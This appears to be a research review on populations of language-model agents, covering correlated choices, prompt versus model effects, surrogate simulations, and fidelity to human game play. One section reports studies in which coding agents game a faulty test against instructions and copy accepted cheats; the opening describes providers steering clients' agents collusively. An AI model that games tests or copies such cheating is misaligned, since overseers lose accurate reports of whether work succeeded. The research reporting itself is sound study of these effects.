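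The difficulty in the proof is deciding whom to punish. Providers see what share of clients took each action, but not who advised them. If cooperation is one percentage point lower than planned, any provider with enough clients could be responsible. The providers therefore take turns being examined. The provider under examination occasionally changes its advice on purpose, at times the others can't predict. Suppose it has 30% of the clients and all of them normally cooperate. It can lower cooperation by 30 points at most, so a drop of 35 points means that someone else has deviated. That clears it, and the examination moves on to the next provider. If too many deviations occur that it could have caused alone, the others punish it for a fixed period.

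A summary of play can reveal the behaviour of a provider with 30% of the clients, but not that of a single agent among thousands. However, the theorem assumes that all providers observe the population's behaviour without error and know one another's market shares, or how those shares vary if they are random. It also assumes that clients stay with their provider and follow its advice. In the example above, a client told to cooperate with another cooperator could avoid a loss of 2 by ignoring the advice. Shaki and colleagues present the work as theory about a possible future, not as a description of current systems, which developers mostly train to help each user separately.

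### Shared errors

Models can link their users' choices without pursuing any strategy. Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between two options with probability 0.5. If the choices are independent, the number choosing the first option averages 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 16. If every pair of choices has a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, as in the crowding games of Mori and Johnson. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is

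√(250 × (1 + 999 × 0.01)) = √2,747.5, or about 52.

A correlation of 0.01 is very small. It would arise if a shared influence, such as a phrase in the day's news, made every agent choose the first option with a probability of 55% on some days and 45% on others. If that probability instead followed a bell curve with the same spread, more than 600 agents would choose the first option about 3% of the time, which would practically never happen if they chose independently. A road or server with room for 600 would therefore be regularly overloaded under the shared influence, but safe if the choices were independent.

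Adding agents does not remove the variation caused by correlated choices. For a million independent agents, the standard deviation of the total is 500, or 0.05% of the population. With a correlation of 0.01 between agents, it is about 50,000, or 5%. At that correlation, the total for a population of any size varies at least as much, as a percentage of the population, as the total for 100 independent agents.

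Using several models can reduce this variation. If four models supply 250 agents each, and choices are correlated only within a model, the standard deviation for 1,000 agents falls from 52 to about 30. The reduction is smaller if different models make the same mistakes. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to match one another's answers, so mixing sizes of one model probably helps less than mixing families. A shared prompt can also make choices correlated across different models.

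### Models against prompts

In the published tournament figures, the outcome varies more with the prompt than with the model, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is its strongest correlate. Among the eight newer models in the table, the prompt accounts for 48% of the variation in aggressive takeovers and the model for 31%. Most of the remaining 21% comes from how particular models respond to particular prompts. When the populations start evenly divided, the shares are almost the same, at 47%, 30% and 23%.

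These percentages depend on which prompts and models the researcher includes, and the three prompts differ a lot. If the prompts were more alike, the model would account for more of the variation. But the prompt also changes how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest aggressive takeovers of the eight models under the direct prompt and the second most after revision.

Results in the guessing game were similar. Under Pan and colleagues' basic prompt, the average guess was about 51 for Qwen2-72B and 32 for MistralAI-8×22B, a difference of 19. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt lowered Qwen's average by about 31.

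Models can still differ under the same prompt. Huynh and colleagues gave five models the same set of prompts. When told that only their own cash mattered, most models contributed less in games with no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

The tournaments have two further weaknesses as comparisons of models. First, the 500 runs all use the same strategies, so they average out chance in the simulation but not in what the models happened to write. If a model wrote another 25 aggressive strategies, the result might change by more than the reported error. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions apply only to the strategies tested. Second, GPT-4o coded all the strategies in the original study, but in the first extension each company's models coded that company's own. A difference between companies could therefore reflect programming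 as well as strategy. *Not a Monolith* fixed this by having GPT-5.4 Mini code everything.

A better design would have each model write several independent sets of strategies for every combination of prompt and game. With six models, ten prompts, three games and five sets of 75 strategies per combination, this would require 67,500 strategies. Generating them would cost about $1,500 at the price reported in *Not a Monolith* ($39.90 for 1,800 strategies). The prompts should include trivial changes of wording, such as the order of the options, as well as real changes of goal. One model should do all the coding, and another should recode a complete sample as a check.

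Researchers could then compare the variation between models with the variation between sets written by the same model under the same prompt. If the ranking of models stayed the same across wordings but not across games, a developer would have to test each model in the intended game. If trivial rewordings changed the ranking, it would be of little use, and the developer would have to test the exact combination of model and prompt. Researchers also need to test mixed populations this way, varying the proportion of each model.

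## How far simulated populations predict real ones

Most of the largest populations in these studies ran on tables, programs or formulas taken from a model, not on live agents. These substitutes may not behave as the model would, and the model may not behave as people would. Both the model and people may also behave differently in a game than agents do in real work.

### What live agents cost

A guessing game that Pan and colleagues ran in 2024 gives an idea of what researchers save by using agents instead of people. A million agents played one round on four machines, each with eight A100 graphics processors. Each agent called its model twice, once to answer and once to extract the number from the answer.

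| Model and prompt | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 12 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B, "think step by step" | 85 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B, "think step by step" | 10.6 hours |

One round took Pan and colleagues 10.6 hours, nearly all of it spent running the models. When they replaced each model call with a one-second pause and a random number, the round took 40 seconds. With the models running, a repeated game of 100 rounds would take 44 days.

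Smaller populations are also expensive for researchers who pay per model call. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin estimates that one run with a thousand agents can cost up to tens of dollars and take up to tens of hours. Collecting 6,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model, enough to fit a surrogate, cost $0.67.

### When one average agent can replace a population

Itkin's main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. He fitted a formula with twelve parameters to the model's decisions, then asked when a single average agent could replace a population of these formulas.

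Suppose each agent has a number x, and everyone sees the population's average, g. An agent's next x is ax + f(g) plus some random noise of its own. Averaging over all N agents gives

next g = ag + f(g) + the average of N noise terms.

All agents see the same g, so f(g) is the same for each of them, and the population differs from the average agent only because of noise. If each agent's noise has standard deviation σ, the average noise across N agents has standard deviation σ/√N. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.05 for 100 agents and 0.005 for 10,000.

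If agents see only what their own community sees, adding members to each community eventually stops reducing the error. Suppose each of 25 communities misreads the signal independently, typically shifting its members' behaviour by 0.1. The population's average is then off by about 0.1/√25 = 0.02, whether each community has ten members or ten thousand. More communities would reduce the error, and so would a formula that tracks each community separately.

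If agents respond only to their neighbours, the result depends on who knows whom. Itkin rebuilt Smallville, a well-known simulated town of 25 agents in which news of a party had reached 13. In his version the news reached about 7 agents if each had four acquaintances, 11 if each had six and 19 if each had ten. When everyone could talk to everyone, it reached all 25. He didn't have the original network, so he couldn't predict the original figure.

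### Testing the rule

Itkin tested the rule on thirteen sets of decisions from models made by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each set he fitted a formula and simulated populations of up to 3,200 agents. Three predictions held in twelve of the thirteen sets: the error vanished when all agents received the same signal, levelled off when communities received different ones, and fell again when the formula tracked each community. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which tracking each community reduced the error by less than the factor of two Itkin had required.

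Two other predictions failed in an earlier test with a DeepSeek model. Itkin had expected errors to cancel out if each agent misread the signal independently. They did for decisions about spending, but for decisions about working the error stayed at 0.018 however many agents there were. He had also expected the error to fall by a factor of four as the number of communities rose from 5 to 80, but it fell by a factor of only 1.93.

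Itkin traced both failures to a response that levels off. Suppose agents work with a probability equal to the signal, up to a maximum of 1. The signal is 1, but half of the agents read it as 0.8 and half as 1.2. An agent with the average reading of 1 would always work, but on average only 90% of the population works, because the agents who read 1.2 can't make up for those who read 0.8. Itkin found this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits them well. The curve he had fitted implies an error of 0.018 and a fall by a factor of about 2.0.

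All of these populations consisted of fitted formulas, so the tests are good evidence about when one formula can replace many, but they don't show that a population of formulas behaves like a population of live agents. Itkin says the strongest test, running a simulation's original models and reproducing its published number, has yet to be done. He also acknowledges that most of the work relies on one model, and that he saved his predictions and results together, so the records can't prove which came first.

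The simulated correlation between inflation and unemployment varies with the choice of language model. EconAgent's published correlation is −0.62, meaning that inflation tends to fall as unemployment rises. Itkin's surrogate, using a prompt that asked for reasoning, gave −0.67 with one DeepSeek model and −0.78 and −0.84 with related models.

A close match to real data can be worthless as evidence that simulated agents behave like people. In EconAgent, output falls as unemployment rises, as it does in real economies, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin got a correlation of −0.998 with households that tossed a coin to decide whether to work, because the simulation calculates output from the number of people working.

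A surrogate fitted at one population size may also be wrong at another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports that the S-shaped formula fit throughout for three models in populations of 20 to 500 agents, but that its parameters shifted somewhat with size. A researcher who fitted the formula at 50 agents could reuse it at 500, but would have to estimate the parameters again.

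### What each substitute leaves out

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | The chance of each choice in every memory state | Reasoning before the answer, conversation, long lists of options |
| Generated strategy | A plan that reacts to the whole record of play | New plans during the game, conversation, errors in following the plan |
| Surrogate | The average response to the variables in the formula | Everything else the agents would see or say, and most differences between them |

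Stored policies are closest to the live model because they use its own probabilities. Flint and colleagues found that the two agreed closely, but each of their populations used a single model and only two words.

A generated strategy can play better than the model that wrote it, because code follows a plan exactly. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 predicted that its partner would alternate but didn't adjust its own moves to match. Willis and colleagues also used low reasoning effort to save money, which may have made the plans worse. They describe their evolutionary analysis as "structural rather than predictive". It identifies which mixtures of models and instructions imitation favours, but not how soon a real population would reach them.

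### The right average from the wrong individuals

Researchers who use language-model agents to learn about people need those agents to behave as people do. Teo concludes from a review of earlier work that models reproduce human behaviour in aggregate but become more deterministic as they become more capable. Bin Tareaf found a weaker match even in aggregate. Most models in a public goods game began near the human level of contributions, but their contributions then moved in the opposite direction to people's.

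The most detailed comparison in a large population comes from Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on two networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

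In each round, a player chose one action towards all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator 0. A player with two cooperating neighbours therefore earned 14 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.

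Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. These are the shares of rounds in which players cooperated:

| Network | People, average | Agents, average | People, standard deviation | Agents, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
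| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. With fixed neighbours, the shape of the network made little difference to cooperation in either group. The agents' average cooperation rates were within ten percentage points of the human ones. On the lattice, this is weak evidence that the model resembles people, because the researchers had picked the best match out of nine.

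The agents were much too alike, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where even identical agents would have faced different situations because they had different numbers of neighbours. On the lattice, the agents may hardly have differed at all. If identical players each cooperated with probability 0.291 over 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.064 by chance alone. Giving the agents personas or varying their temperature made little difference, and Qwen3 32B agents were also less varied than people.

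Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared people with imaginary players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate. In two of the four conditions, these players reproduced the spread of human behaviour better than the language-model agents did. The agents therefore fell short of a low standard in those conditions, although the imaginary players had the advantage of starting from the correct average.

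The agents also reached their average level of cooperation by following different rules from people. The researchers measured how likely a player was to cooperate given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had just cooperated. On the lattice, the agents' probabilities differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 after defecting. After defecting, the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 39-point difference to 25 points, so human inconsistency may explain some, but not all, of the gap.

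These differences matter when someone uses a simulation to test a policy. Two populations could each cooperate 30% of the time, one because everyone cooperates in 30% of rounds, and the other because 30% of people always cooperate and the rest never do. A bonus that persuades anyone who already cooperates at least a quarter of the time to always cooperate would raise cooperation to 100% in the first population and leave it at 30% in the second.

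### Cheating among coding agents

In a matrix game, defecting is an allowed move, but agents at work can also do things their instructions forbid, and other agents can learn to do the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

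Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing which code had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was only 12% at the same point. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

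The planted cheater can't have directly caused all of this cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the agents who weren't planted, so most of the 11% who cheated at first had probably not seen its code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, although the evidence from small teams is much broader.

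These experiments show the effect of approval, which a payoff table leaves out. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users mostly copy those who earn more, but these agents often copied behaviour that had led to a penalty. One reason may be that the record also showed them how to pass a test they were otherwise failing.

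The critical masses measured in naming games do not predict whether cheating will spread. An agent that adopts a rare word in a naming game loses points until others adopt it too, but an agent that cheats passes the test whatever its neighbours do. Cheating might therefore spread from one agent in 256, even though that is 0.4% of the population, far below most naming-game thresholds.

Cheating depended heavily on the model. With a single accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the task, because Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

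### A social network without people

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and chose who saw whose work. On Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents, the agents decide for themselves whom to follow and when to post, reply or search. Each has a memory and usually a "backstory", a prompt that describes its personality. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

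Agents tended to follow others like themselves. When an agent followed others, its posts were 1.91 times as similar to theirs as to those of other agents. The similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold in a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Agents' posts also became less similar to their backstories.

We would expect this if agents influenced one another, but the whole platform might also have become more uniform, for instance because its operator changed the underlying model. In that case, unconnected agents would also have become more alike. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

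A classifier that saw only an agent's backstory could still predict whether the agent's posts were positive or negative about humans, with an F1 score of 80.1, where 100 is perfect. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 83.3. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. Even these small gains may not be due to the neighbours' influence, since agents choose neighbours who resemble them.

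The agents' network resembled human social networks only in part. About 43% of follows were mutual, which is similar to human networks, but political sorting was much weaker. On a scale from 0 (ignoring politics when following others) to 1 (following only one's own side), the agents scored 0.13 and people 0.58. More agents also had between 10 and 25 connections than is typical of people.

A matrix game fixes the options and usually the partners, so it can't show agents sorting themselves into groups or inventing something new to agree on. On the Chirper.ai network, 1,833 agents took up the hashtag #AIRights, which began with a well-connected agent, while #KillAllHumans began with a marginal one and reached only 91. This fits the finding of Passaro and colleagues that well-connected agents can overturn a convention most easily, though two hashtags are very little evidence. The agents had no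 stated payoffs, so researchers can't calculate how much an agent would gain by deviating or tell whether the network was in equilibrium.

### Checking whether game results carry over

A game result generalises to another setting if it predicts in advance what the same models do there, and does so more accurately than tests of each model alone.

Willis and colleagues offer a suitable test case, in which many assistants share an online service that slows down for everyone if too many send requests at once. Researchers could build a working version, give the agents real jobs to finish, and use the same models and instructions as in the common-pool game. If the game's results carry over, groups of 64 will waste far more of the resource than groups of 4, and Gemini will do well in small groups even under selfish instructions. If neither happened, the game would be a poor guide to shared services,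 even if researchers had measured its results carefully.

The test would need several versions of the task. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites evidence that the story around a game can change a model's strategy even when the payoffs stay the same. A prediction that held for only one story would not help a developer much.

Conformity would be a useful second test. Researchers could measure each model's majority force with the meaningless options k and z, then see whether the most conformist models copy the most cheats in Vaid's networks. The existing results suggest they might not. Claude Opus 4.8 followed even narrow majorities in Itkin's test, while Claude Opus 5.5 copied no cheats. These are different versions of Claude, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model may readily follow others when nothing is at stake and refuse to copy them when they break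 a rule.

Records from real services could provide a further check. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data for language models have already overloaded some small code-hosting sites. The common-pool results suggest that each program would send more requests as the number of operators grew. Researchers could test this if such a site's logs identified each operator's programs.
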